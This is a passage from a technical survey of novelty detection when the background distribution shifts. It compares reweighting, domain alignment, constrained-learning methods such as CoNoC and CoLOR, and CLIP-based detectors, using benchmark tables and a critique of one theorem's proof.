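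Testing thousands of inputs this way creates a further problem because their p-values all depend on the same source examples. Jin and Candès developed a selection procedure that handles this dependence. If the weights are known exactly, the expected share of false alarms among the flags is at most a chosen level q times the share of known inputs in the target. With q at 10% and 5% of the target novel, that limit is 9.5%. This bound concerns precision, which operators usually care about more than the false alarm rate, but the procedure may still find none of the novel inputs.

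In simulations with 50 features, where outliers made up 10% to 50% of the test data, false alarms stayed within the limit. They also stayed within it in a bank's records of 41,188 marketing calls, where the rare successful calls were the outliers. But Jin and Candès created the shift in the bank data themselves, by selecting people by age, marital status, education and housing, so they knew the weights. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) describes a similar case with text, where researchers collect harmless prompts from a chosen group of people and then screen prompts from the general public. If the researchers know how they chose the group, they can calculate the weights.

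No such record exists for hidden subtypes, so *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) estimates the weights by training a classifier to separate source from test inputs. This can keep the test from flagging novel inputs. Mountains occur only in the target, so the classifier might give one a weight of 200. In the shop example, its p-value would then be 200/1,200, or 17%, even if it scored higher than every source photograph. The paper caps extreme weights at the 95th percentile, which helps as long as the novel class is rare. If the cap were 9, the bakeries' weight, the mountain's p-value would fall to 0.9%.

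*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives an example where weighting restores control of false alarms after a covariate shift. One example does not show when estimated weights are reliable, and *WATCH* (2025) notes that researchers have done little to test their accuracy. *WATCH* proposes monitoring the weighted p-values during deployment. An extreme value is evidence that either the relation between inputs and labels has changed or the weights are wrong, but it may not show which.

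### When the unlabelled class was already there

Hammoudeh and Lowd allow the known data to shift without limit, even to kinds of input that never occurred in the source data. But they assume that the class without labels stays the same, that it was already present in an earlier unlabelled collection, and that its share is known in both the earlier and the new collection.

Suppose a team has labelled photographs of bookshops and an unlabelled archive from last year that contains bookshops and mountains. One method first uses the labelled bookshops to estimate how likely each archive photograph is to show a mountain. It then uses the archive, weighted by those probabilities, as examples of mountains, and counts anything in this year's data that doesn't look like them as familiar. This would include florists, even if they had never appeared before.

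In one experiment, the known class was odd digits and the other class was even digits. The labelled data contained only 7s and 9s, while the target data had all five odd digits. This method misclassified 8.3% of the images, against 26.8% for a method based on density ratios. Reweighting could not have corrected this shift, because the labelled data had no 1s, 3s or 5s to weight. When there was no shift, the ordinary nnPU method did better than both.

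The approach suits an unlabelled class that has existed for some time, such as legitimate email in a collection where only spam has labels. It doesn't suit COVID-19 in early 2020, because an archive from 2019 would contain no cases to learn from, and the method would have to treat the new patients as a shift in the known classes.

### Alignment with an option to reject

Alignment methods are meant for changes that reweighting cannot correct, such as a shift from photographs of chairs to drawings of them. They train a network so that its features for source and target inputs have the same distribution, which lets a classifier trained on photographs also work on drawings.

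Complete alignment is harmful when the target contains a novel class. The source has no mountains, so the two distributions can match only if mountain photographs get the features of shops or workplaces, and a detector that uses those features can no longer find the mountains. Complete alignment also does harm when class proportions change. If shopping places fall from 50% to 20% of the known data, a perfect match would give the features of shops to workplace photographs that make up at least 30% of the known target data. Alignment does less harm when the change is within a class, such as from bookshops to bakeries, because a bakery with a bookshop's features still ends up in the right class.

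Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, tried to prevent this by letting the network reject some target inputs. Later papers call the method BODA. Its classifier has one output for each known class and one for "unknown". Training has two opposing parts:

- The classifier learns to label source inputs correctly and to give every target input a probability of 0.5 of being unknown.
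- The feature network learns to push that probability away from 0.5, towards 0 if the input resembles known classes and towards 1 if it does not.

Background shift makes the choice of direction unreliable. If the features are fixed and the two collections are the same size, the classifier's best value for "unknown" is half the probability that the input came from the target. In the example with 100 source bakeries and 855 target bakeries, this value is 0.45 for bakeries, 0.50 for mountains and 0.05 for bookshops. Bakeries start close to the dividing line, so a small error can put them on the wrong side, and further training then pushes them towards rejection. Training would push a mountain slightly below the line towards the shops.

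Saito and colleagues concluded from their own tests that the model was rejecting many known target images as unknown in this way. On Office, a collection of pictures of office objects, average accuracy was almost always higher with the unknown class included than on the known classes alone. In the label-shift tests by Garg and colleagues, BODA detected 82% of the novel images in CIFAR-100 but classified only 18% of the known ones correctly. On CIFAR-10 it detected only 42% of the novel images, so the balance between the two errors varied widely between datasets.

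SHOT, by Jian Liang, Dapeng Hu and Jiashi Feng, adapts a classifier to target data without access to the source data. It keeps the classifier's final layer fixed and retrains the feature network on target inputs so that predictions become more confident. Its open-set version sets aside the inputs with the most uncertain predictions as unknown. This helps only if novel inputs already get more uncertain predictions than known ones. If bakeries are a known class and mountains are novel, for example, the method may set aside an unfamiliar-looking bakery as unknown, and training may make the model even more confident that a mountain is an office.

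Source images often contain things outside their labelled class, such as a hillside behind a shop window. ANNA, which Wuyang Li and three co-authors published in 2023, uses these regions as stand-ins for novel content and aligns known and novel regions separately. This provides some information about what is not a shop before any novel class appears. The benefit presumably depends on how closely those regions resemble the real novel class. Chaudhari and colleagues found that ANNA handled a change in subtypes better than BODA or SHOT, though it too lost precision.

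### What the usual benchmarks change

Chaudhari and colleagues point out that researchers usually test such methods on collections like Office-Home and VisDA, where the source might be photographs and the target sketches, or the source computer-generated images and the target real ones. A good score on these collections shows that a method can recognise a chair in a new style, but it is weak evidence about how the method handles a target where the style is unchanged and armchairs have replaced office chairs.

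Style changes also break support overlap, since a source of photographs contains no sketches. Garg and colleagues object that the right answer on such benchmarks depends on intuition about which images mean the same thing, and that no stated condition guarantees a method will find it. In their label-shift tests, several alignment methods improved without the parts of the training objective that encourage alignment. Label shift does not change how the images of each class look, so alignment had nothing to correct.

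Test-time adaptation, which updates a model as inputs arrive, has the same difficulty as SHOT. One common version makes the model more confident about each new batch. If the batch contains mountains, the update can make the model more confident in the wrong labels it gives them, unless something screens them out first, which is itself novelty detection under shift. Chaudhari and colleagues list combining test-time adaptation with their own detector as future work.

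## Capping false alarms on past data

Reweighting and alignment try to undo a background shift before looking for novelty. Constrained learning leaves the shift in place and trains the detector by the rule that the earlier error bound suggested, with β as the cap on source flags:

maximise the share of target flagged, subject to share of source flagged ≤ β

Suppose again that bakeries rise from 10% to 90% of the known photographs and that mountains make up 5% of the target. A detector that may flag at most 1% of the source could not flag every bakery, because bakeries are 10% of the source, but it could flag every mountain, because the source has none.

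The rule needs no subtype labels and no estimate of how much each subtype has grown. A team can use its source data to check whether a detector stays within the cap. The cap does little to prevent false alarms on a subtype that made up less than β of the source, such as the pharmacies in the earlier example.

Even with common subtypes, the rule rewards a detector for using the whole cap. After flagging all the mountains, a flexible detector could still flag a tenth of the bakeries, because that tenth makes up only 1% of the source, which is within the cap. But that tenth makes up 8.55% of the target, so just 37% of the detector's flags would be mountains. With a cap of 0.1%, the same detector could flag only a hundredth of the bakeries, and precision would rise to 85%.

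The idea is older than its use against background shift. Wald and Saria trace it to early work on learning from positive and unlabelled data, where researchers saw that constrained optimisation might help but expected it to be too difficult. Constraints later seemed unnecessary because newer methods worked without them as long as the known data stayed the same. Meanwhile, algorithmic fairness researchers developed practical ways to train classifiers under limits on how often they give a certain answer, and a cap on source flags is one such limit.

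### CoNoC

Wald and Saria call their method CoNoC, for "constrained novel category detection". When they trained a detector directly on the rule above, it performed poorly, and they think the labels implied by the rule are the cause. The source labels are all correct, because no source input is novel. But maximising flags on the target treats every target input as a positive example, and in the example above 95% of them are known. A flexible model can memorise these wrong labels.

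CoNoC therefore swaps the two parts of the problem:

minimise the share of source flagged, subject to share of target flagged ≥ a

Here a is the minimum share of the target data that the detector must flag, and the team chooses its value. The detector now learns mostly from the correctly labelled data, and the target data is used only to check that the detector meets this minimum.

If a is right, solving the swapped problem also gives a best detector under the original rule. Suppose the best detector under the original rule flags 5% of the target. With a set to 5%, the swapped problem yields a detector that flags at least as much of the target and no more of the source, so it is just as good under the original rule. But nobody knows the right a in advance. The table shows what different values would produce in the example, assuming the detector can pick out any fraction of the bakeries.

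| Required share of target | What the detector flags | Share of source flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Two fifths of the mountains | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | All the mountains | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | All the mountains and 6% of the bakeries | 0.6% | 50% |
| 20% | All the mountains and 18% of the bakeries | 1.8% | 25% |

### Training with a multiplier

Training by gradient steps needs a loss that changes smoothly, and a count of flags jumps whenever an input crosses the threshold. CoNoC uses two smooth substitutes. On the source, it uses the log-loss, which is small when the model confidently scores an input as familiar. On the target, it replaces each yes-or-no flag with a sigmoid, a curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the threshold. The two parts form a Lagrangian, a single loss that includes the constraint as a penalty:

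loss = average log-loss on source + λ × (a − smoothed share of target flagged)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily a shortfall in flags counts. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Change the detector slightly to reduce the loss at the current λ.
2. Raise λ if the detector flags less of the target than required, and lower it, though never below zero, if the detector flags more.

If a is 5% and the smoothed share is 2%, λ keeps growing until the gain from flagging more of the target outweighs the added loss on the source. Mountains should cross the threshold before bakeries, because flagging mountains adds the least loss on the source.

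Wald and Saria print the formula with the bracket the other way round. As printed, it would favour a detector that flags nothing, so the form above follows the constraint they state in words and in the swapped problem.

Because of the smoothing, the required share is only a loose guide to how many inputs the finished detector will flag. If every target input had a sigmoid value of 0.05, for example, the smoothed share would be exactly 5%, but no input would cross the threshold.

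### Choosing among candidates

CoNoC deals with the unknown a by trying several values:

1. Set aside part of the source and part of the target as validation data.
2. Train a detector for each candidate value of a.
3. Discard every detector that flags β or more of the validation source.
4. Keep the remaining detector that flags the most of the validation target.

The last two steps apply the original rule, which caps false alarms on the source data. They also determine when during training to save each detector. A team can use the procedure without any labelled examples of the novel class.

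In the table above, the procedure would reject the 20% candidate and choose the 10% one over the perfect detector at 5%, because the 10% detector flags more of the target and stays within the cap. Half of the 10% detector's flags would be bakeries, but it could still rank every mountain above every bakery. Its AUROC would then be perfect, and a higher threshold would remove the false alarms.

A detector that exceeds the cap can also pass validation by chance. One that truly flags 1.5% of the source has about a 7% chance of flagging under 1% of 1,000 validation inputs, and searching over many candidates and stages of training makes it more likely that one such detector will pass.

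### CoNoC on patients and cells

Wald and Saria compared CoNoC with a domain discriminator and with propensity weighting on the MIMIC-III patient records and the Tabula Muris cells. On the patient records, CoNoC had the highest AUROC in 12 of 15 repetitions and the highest AUPRC in 13. On the cells, it had the highest AUROC in 6 of 8 repetitions and the highest AUPRC in 7.

| | Patients, AUROC | Patients, AUPRC | Cells, AUROC | Cells, AUPRC |
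|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNoC | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Domain discriminator | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

CoNoC's gains are consistent but moderate. On the patient data, it lost on AUROC in three repetitions, each time by 0.002 or less. Its two losses on the cell data were larger, about 0.04 each.

Two features of the tests limit what we can conclude from the count of wins. All 15 repetitions on the patient data used the same medical condition as the novel class, and only the shift varied. To create a shift, Wald and Saria put a random 10% to 100% of each known group into the source and the rest into the target. At least a tenth of every group was therefore in the source, which largely guaranteed support overlap. None of the tests included a subtype that first appears after training, as florists do.

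The novel shares are also uncertain. The main paper gives a range of 0.5% to 6%, but the supplement by Wald and Saria lists about 7.5% for the patients and 1% to 24% for the cells. The gap between CoNoC and the other methods was somewhat smaller on cells with a large novel share. Every method performed poorly on cell types that made up less than 0.2% of the target, and Wald and Saria left those out.

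The two-dimensional example helps explain why CoNoC's advantage disappeared when the background didn't shift. Without the shift, the two methods learned almost the same direction for separating the groups and differed mainly in where they placed the threshold.

CoNoC was less successful at deciding how many inputs to flag. Wald and Saria treated the flagged share of the target as an estimate of the novel share and measured its relative error. If the true share is 4% and the detector flags 1%, the error is 75%. CoNoC's average error was 44% on the patients and 76% on the cells. A domain discriminator with its threshold set to flag less than 10% of the source did about as well, with errors of 55% and 72%. A standard estimator that assumes no shift had an error of 28% on the patients but 660% on the cells. Capping source flags seems to prevent errors that large, even when the cap is added to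 an ordinary discriminator after training. Training with the constraint mainly improved the ranking.

The best cap depends on how well the features separate the novel class. A cap of 1% worked on both datasets. Lower caps improved the results on the cell data, and high caps reduced CoNoC's performance to roughly that of the discriminator. Lower caps did not help on the patient data, where the novel class was harder to separate in the oracle test.

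### CoLOR trains all the candidates at once

CoNoC trains a separate model for every candidate share. Wald and Saria used a linear model for the patients and a small neural network for the cells, so ten training runs were affordable. They would be expensive with a large image model. Chaudhari and colleagues reduced them to one with CoLOR, short for "constrained learning for open-set recognition". Its network has three parts:

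- A shared part turns each input into features.
- The classification heads, one for each known class, use those features to sort known inputs. A head is a small final layer that produces one output.
- The novelty heads use the same features to score novelty. Each head has its own required share and its own multiplier.

CoLOR trains everything with one loss. With the sign of the constraint corrected as before, it is

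loss = average over source of (classification loss + sum over novelty heads of log-loss) + sum over novelty heads of λ_j × (a_j − smoothed share of target flagged by head j)

The classification loss uses the labels of the source data. The log-loss trains every novelty head to score source inputs as familiar, and the last sum pushes head j to flag at least a share a_j of the target. Chaudhari and colleagues print this constraint reversed, as an upper limit on the share a head may flag, which a head that flagged nothing would satisfy. An earlier formula in the same paper has the correct direction.

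After training, CoLOR selects a novelty head the same way CoNoC selects a model. It discards heads that flag 1% or more of the validation source, then returns the remaining head that flags the most of the validation target, along with the classification heads. If the team starts from a pretrained network, it can train only the last layers and leave the rest unchanged.

Chaudhari and colleagues used ten novelty heads in all their main experiments, with required shares of 2%, then 5% to 45% in steps of five points. They started at 2% because the competing methods failed when the novel class made up less than 1% of the target. They stopped at 45% because a class that common is easy to find by looking at a random sample. For other datasets, they suggest treating some known classes as novel and checking which candidate shares make those classes detectable.

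RECO-SLIP adapts the same constrained approach to graphs, where the inputs are connected items, by adding the task of predicting which items are linked.

### How much single heads vary

Chaudhari and colleagues report the results of all ten heads in five repetitions on the scene photographs, with water, ice and snow scenes as the novel class. Each repetition used a different random seed and shift, and the novel share was about 6%. The table gives the AUPRC of four of the heads and of the selected head. When two heads tied for selection after rounding, it gives both values.

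| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head with required share 2% | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Head with required share 5% | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Head with required share 20% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Head with required share 45% | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Selected head | 0.93 or 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 or 0.86 | 0.94 or 0.95 | 0.97 |
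| Share of target flagged by selected head | 18% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 18% |

The 5% head had a required share close to the true 6%, yet in run 3 it ranked photographs no better than chance. Differences between the shifts alone cannot explain this, because all ten heads in that run used the same data and shared features, yet three scored between 0.85 and 0.87 while the other seven scored 0.05 or 0.06. A team that trained only one head could easily end up with a useless detector, even with a good guess at the novel share.

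The selection step makes the method dependable here. In every run, the selected head came within about 0.02 of the best of the ten, and selecting it required no labelled novelties. However, a head can flag much of the target and still perform at chance level. One of the chance-level heads in run 3 flagged 9% of the target, more than the selected head did in run 4.

The last row confirms the concern about unused room under the cap. If 6% of the target was novel, a head that flagged 18% of the target had a precision of at most 33%, and one that flagged 8% had a precision of at most 75%. The same heads had AUPRC values between 0.85 and 0.97, so they must have ranked most novel photographs near the top. A threshold higher than CoLOR's natural one could have removed many of the false alarms, but a team would have needed a way to choose it without target labels.

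The heads also missed their required shares, often by a wide margin. In every run, the 45% head flagged less of the target than the 2% head did, between 0% and 7%. The smoothing may be responsible, because a head can reach a smoothed share of 45% by giving many inputs sigmoid values just under 0.5. The candidate shares therefore produce a varied set of detectors to choose from, but are poor estimates of how much each one will flag.

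### Sensitivity to the grid and the cap

The number of candidates made little difference. With between two and ten heads spread over the range from 2% to 45%, AUPRC on the scene photographs stayed between 0.90 and 0.97 for all three kinds of novel scene. The range mattered more. Chaudhari and colleagues kept ten heads and changed the required shares, with the following effect on AUPRC:

| Range of required shares | Water, ice and snow | Mountains, hills and deserts | Forests and fields |
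|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 45% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 20% to 45% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 40% to 45% | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% to 100% | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Leaving out the low values reduced performance a great deal on water scenes and much less on the other two. AUROC hardly changed, staying at 0.95 or above, so the decline was concentrated near the top of the ranking. Accuracy on the known classes also fell, from about 84% to between 73% and 79% in nearly all of these tests. This is likely because all the heads share their features. Training a head to flag 90% of a target in which 6% is novel pushes the features towards separating old known inputs from new ones, and the classification heads use those same features.

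The effect of required shares below 2% remains unknown, because the published results for them appear to contain a copying error. Chaudhari and colleagues state that lower values change little, and they list results for a grid from 0.1% to 1%. But all twelve numbers for that grid are identical to those listed for a different experiment, which used two heads between 2% and 45%. The results listed for the next two grids also repeat the numbers from that experiment.

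Chaudhari and colleagues kept β at 1% on every dataset without tuning it. When they raised it to as much as 5% on the scene photographs, AUPRC stayed at roughly 0.9 or above. These scenes are easy to separate from the indoor photographs, so this result may not hold where novel and known inputs look more alike.

### A theorem about models that can memorise

The earlier error bound does not cover models that can memorise their training data, so Chaudhari and colleagues offer a theorem for one such model, a linear detector with more features than training examples. Their artificial data have one known class and three clusters:

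- Source inputs lie around a point μ.
- Known target inputs lie around −μ, so the length of μ measures the size of the background shift.
- Novel inputs lie around −η, where η is perpendicular to μ and its length measures the strength of the novelty signal.

Each input also has random noise of total length about 1, spread thinly over all the features. Known inputs have no noise along η, so a detector that used only that direction would make no mistakes.

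The detector's novelty score is w·x, a weighted sum of the features. Both methods choose the smallest weights that satisfy their requirements on the training data:

| | Source inputs | Target inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | w·x ≤ −1 | w·x ≥ 1 |
| Constrained rule | w·x ≤ 0 | w·x ≥ 1 |

According to the theorem, if the novel class is rare, the shift is large and the novelty signal is weak, then with high probability the discriminator's AUROC is below 0.5 and the constrained rule's is above 0.9.

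The discriminator can give all the known target inputs a score of 1 with a small weight along μ. It must also give a score of 1 to the few novel inputs in the training data, and memorising the noise in each of them takes smaller weights than using the weak signal η. New novel inputs have different noise, so they score close to 0, while new known inputs still score about 1. The discriminator therefore ranks new known inputs above new novel ones, when it should do the reverse.

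### What the conditions require

The paper states the conditions in several versions that do not agree. In the version with a full proof, they include

- length of η ≥ 16 / √n_target
- length of μ ≤ ½ √n_known
- length of η / length of μ ≤ 1 / (8 + 8√(n_target × n_novel))

where n_known and n_novel count the known and novel inputs in the target. The last two conditions together keep the length of η below 1 / (16√n_novel). Since the first requires it to be at least 16 / √n_target, the novel share n_novel / n_target must be below 1 in 65,536. Two other versions in the appendix work out at about 1 in 1,820 and 1 in 1,024. The main text instead limits the ratio of the lengths to 4 divided by the total number of training inputs. As printed, that limit is so strict that no values satisfy all the conditions.

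About 6% of the scene photographs were novel, roughly 4,000 times the proved version's limit of 1 in 65,000 inputs. A class at that limit would be far rarer than the cell types that Wald and Saria excluded because every method did badly on them.

The required shift is just as extreme, with the source and the known target inputs at least 32 standard deviations apart along μ. Support overlap then holds only in theory, because no realistic sample of source data would contain anything like a known target input. In the earlier example, by contrast, a tenth of the source photographs showed bakeries.

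### Why the claim about the constrained rule looks wrong

Any weights that meet the discriminator's requirements also meet the constrained rule's, since a score of at most −1 is also at most 0. The upside-down detector therefore meets both sets of requirements. The remaining question is whether the constrained rule can find smaller weights that rank the novel inputs correctly.

A case within the listed limits suggests that it cannot. Suppose the source and the target have a million inputs each, ten of them novel, with a shift of length 450, a novelty signal of length 0.016, and so many features that the noise in any two inputs is practically perpendicular. Memorising the noise in the ten novel inputs requires weights of length about √10, or 3.2, and the weight along μ adds almost nothing to this. To rank new novel inputs above new known ones, a detector would have to use η, which requires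 weights of length about 1/0.016, or 62. The constrained rule selects the smaller weights, so it produces almost the same upside-down ranking as the discriminator.

The proof appears to contain an error in its estimate of how large a bad detector's weights must be. The estimate relies on the average of the target examples, which the proof gives as a vector whose two signals have equal size and opposite signs. But nearly all target examples are from known classes, so their average is almost exactly −μ.

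This does not count against CoLOR, because the theorem covers only a simplified rule. That rule requires every target input to score at least 1, so it has to flag the entire target. CoLOR requires each head to flag only a share of the target, which lets a detector avoid flagging the bakeries. The theorem therefore doesn't support CoLOR, and the case for the method has to rest on the general argument for the constrained rule and on experiments.

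### Synthetic tests

Chaudhari and colleagues also ran CoLOR and a discriminator on artificial data of this kind, with 3,000 features and 2,000 training inputs. The novel share was 15% and the novelty signal was ten times as long as the shift, so these tests are far outside the theorem's conditions. In one series, they reduced the angle between μ and η, which makes the novel class harder to separate:

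| Angle between μ and η | Discriminator, AUROC | CoLOR, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 45° | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 22.5° | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 11.25° | 0.03 | 0.29 |

CoLOR did much better than the discriminator when the two directions were clearly different. When the angle between them was 11.25°, both methods ranked most novel inputs below most known ones. The paper places the novel class at −η in one description and at +η in another, and these scores fit +η. In that case, a small angle puts the novel inputs on the same side as the source data, where they are hard to flag without also flagging source inputs.

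In a second series, Chaudhari and colleagues kept the directions perpendicular and weakened the novelty signal. CoLOR's AUROC was 0.94 at the signal's original length, 0.86 at half that length, 0.70 at three tenths and 0.46 at a fifth. When the signal was as long as the shift, the AUROC was 0.09 for CoLOR and 0.01 for the discriminator. According to the theorem, the AUROC should exceed 0.9 for novelty signals much weaker than the shift, but in these tests CoLOR ranked novel inputs well only when the signal was several times as strong as the shift.

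## Whether better representations remove the problem

Constrained learning changes how a detector learns. Another approach changes the representation, the internal features that a network computes from each input. If a bakery and a bookshop have the same features, a detector that uses those features cannot react when one replaces the other.

Ideally, every subtype within a class would produce the same distribution of features r:

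p(r | class, subtype) = p(r | class)

If a representation gave bakeries and bookshops the same feature distribution, the features of shopping places would have that distribution under any mix of the two. If the class shares also changed, this would be label shift, which methods such as PULSE can correct. If only the mix of subtypes changed, a domain discriminator would give bakeries and bookshops the same target-to-source ratio, so only the mountains would stand out as novel.

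Features that only partly reach this ideal would still help. In the earlier example of a source-only detector, an influx of bakeries raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 44%. If better features cut the share of bakeries flagged from 62% to 10%, the same shift would raise the false alarm rate only from 2.4% to 7.6%.

### What the features may leave out

The main objection is that features which discard variation may also discard whatever marks a novel class. A network trained only to tell shops from workplaces could rely on a single feature, such as whether goods are for sale. It would treat bakeries and bookshops alike and might still classify every known photograph correctly. But a mountain has no goods for sale, so it would get the same features as an office, and no detector built on those features could tell the two apart, even if the novel class is separable from the known ones in the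 photographs themselves.

Some evidence suggests that networks lose useful information on the way to their output. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and computed a novelty score from every layer. They then used the correct answers to pick the best hidden layer for each set of novel images. For novel classes that resembled the known ones, the best hidden layer reached an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.88 at the output. For very different images, the figures were 0.96 and 0.91.

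These gains are larger than anyone could achieve in practice, because they depend on using an oracle to select among many layers and to set whether a high or a low score meant "novel". The best layer varied from one set of novel images to another. When Guglielmo and Masana combined all the layers without an oracle, their best combination scored 0.85 and 0.89, below the ordinary output.

Using earlier layers also restores sensitivity to shift. Those layers respond to edges and textures, and Guglielmo and Masana found that several of them detected corrupted CIFAR-10 images better than the output did, though a novelty detector should accept such images.

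### Replacing an ImageNet network with CLIP

Chaudhari and colleagues used the SUN397 scene photographs to compare two backbones, the pretrained networks that supply the features. ResNet50 was trained on ImageNet, and ViT-L/14, a large network from the CLIP family, was trained on images paired with text. The table gives the average AUPRC with and without a change in the mix of indoor subtypes.

| | ResNet50, no shift | ResNet50, shift | CLIP, no shift | CLIP, shift |
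|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| uPU | 0.94 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| CoLOR | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| CAC | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| PULSE | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| BODA | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Class anchor clustering (CAC) is a source-only method. It trains the network to gather each known class around a fixed point and scores inputs by their distance from those points.

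CLIP helped in two ways. It reduced the loss from the shift for the discriminator and uPU, with the discriminator's loss falling from 0.46 with ResNet50 to 0.13 with CLIP. CAC improved even more under shift, from 0.18 to 0.79, because CLIP's features made the outdoor scenes easier for it to recognise as new, whatever the mix of indoor ones. Its loss from the shift barely changed, from 0.11 with ResNet50 to 0.09 with CLIP. PULSE followed the same pattern, though its loss from the shift grew.

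The discriminator with CLIP ranked novel photographs slightly less well than CoLOR did with the much weaker ResNet50, so in this experiment a better training rule helped at least as much as a better backbone. The choice of rule mattered less with CLIP, where CoLOR led the discriminator by 0.08, compared with 0.37 with ResNet50. BODA got worse under shift with CLIP, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance.

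The experiment cannot show which property of CLIP was responsible. The two backbones differ in design, size, training data and training objective.

Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that a classifier more robust to the shift would probably also detect novelty better. With CLIP, the accuracy of a classifier trained only on source data did rise on the shifted known classes, from 72% to 97%. But accuracy is a poor guide to detection when the features stay the same. With ResNet50, CAC classified 85% of the known target photographs correctly and CoLOR 83%, yet their AUPRCs were 0.18 and 0.91. A classifier only has to tell shops from workplaces, so it can label a bakery correctly and still give it a high novelty score.

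### Stronger networks on images that look different

Other researchers have tested stronger networks on known classes whose appearance changes. These tests are harsher than a change in subtype proportions, because the known classes may then include examples unlike any in the training data.

*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2024) compared a ResNet-50 that classified 74% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly with a vision transformer that classified 85% correctly. It used AUROC to measure how well several scores separated ordinary ImageNet pictures from novel classes, and from ImageNet pictures with severe blur, noise, snow or brightness changes. A novelty detector should have a high AUROC in the first comparison and one close to 0.5 in the second.

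| Score | ResNet-50, novel classes | ResNet-50, corrupted known images | Transformer, novel classes | Transformer, corrupted known images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| ViM | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

With ResNet-50, all three scores reacted more strongly to corruption than to a new class. The transformer reversed this for the first two scores, which is an improvement, but an AUROC of about 0.8 on corrupted pictures still means many false alarms. The score in the last row, which averages over all layers, detected novel classes fairly well with the transformer but reacted even more strongly to corruption. This fits what Guglielmo and Masana found about early layers.

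*COOkeD* tests CLIP more directly. It measures how well a simple confidence score separates novel images from known ones, first when the known images are ordinary ImageNet pictures, then when they include corrupted pictures, drawings and other unusual versions of the same classes. The novel images stay the same, so any drop in AUROC comes from the change in the known images. In the table, "similar" novel classes resemble ImageNet's and "distant" ones do not.

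| | Similar, ordinary known | Similar, shifted known | Distant, ordinary known | Distant, shifted known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 fine-tuned on ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| CLIP with a final layer trained on ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| CLIP given only the class names | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The detector in the second row uses CLIP's features but still lost slightly more than the ordinary network. The version in the third row, which compares each image with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and uses no ImageNet training pictures, lost least. Since both rows use the same image features, the second row's extra loss must come from the layer trained on source data. That layer raised accuracy on the shifted set from 59%, which CLIP reached with class names alone, to 62%, so the more accurate classifier was again the worse detector.

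Full fine-tuning can also make CLIP less robust. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet does notably worse on sketches and other unusual pictures of ImageNet's classes.

A larger version of CLIP reduced the loss without removing it. With a trained final layer and a slightly different score, AUROC averaged over similar and distant classes fell from 0.81 to 0.62 for the smaller model and from 0.87 to 0.72 for the larger one. CLIP also does not always beat a good score on an ordinary network. In full-spectrum detection on ImageNet, which accepts shifted images of known classes, *COOkeD* combined a ResNet50 with the larger CLIP and reached 0.75. SCALE, a method that rescales the activations of a trained network, reached 0.77 with the ResNet50 alone. On a smaller set of 200 ImageNet classes, the combination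 with CLIP did better than SCALE, with 0.80 against 0.66.

These results are much less favourable to CLIP than those on SUN397, most likely because the kind of shift is different. On SUN397, source and target bakeries look alike and only their number changes, whereas a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs may be given its first drawing of a cat at test time.

### A detector that ignores the source data

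Zero-shot detection takes the advantage of CLIP with class names a step further. ZOC, by Sepideh Esmaeilpour, Bing Liu and two co-authors, needs only the names of the known classes. It works in three steps:

1. A text model looks at CLIP's features for an image and suggests words that might describe it, such as "snow" or "peak".
2. CLIP compares the image with the names of the known classes and with the suggested words, and divides a total probability of 1 among them.
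3. The novelty score is the probability that goes to the suggested words.

If the names "shopping" and "workplace" together receive 10% for a mountain photograph, its score is 0.9.

The shift hardly affected ZOC in the tests by Chaudhari and colleagues. Its average AUPRC on SUN397 was 0.23 with the shift and 0.22 without, and its AUROC was 0.82 in both cases. Their conclusion that a shift between source and target is irrelevant to such a method is too strong. ZOC gives each photograph the same score whatever the source data contain, but its false alarms still rise when the subtypes it scores highly become more common, as they do for any detector that is fixed after training. The tests varied the subtypes at random, so harmful and helpful changes could have cancelled out in the average.

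ZOC's robustness is also of limited use when it detects novel classes poorly. The discriminator with ResNet50 reached 0.54 on the same shifted photographs. But on CIFAR-100, ZOC averaged 0.74, far above CoLOR's 0.33. The novel share averaged about 7% in both cases, so ZOC's two figures are roughly comparable. The comparison with CoLOR is uneven, because CoLOR had to train a small network from scratch on CIFAR-100, while ZOC used a pretrained CLIP model.

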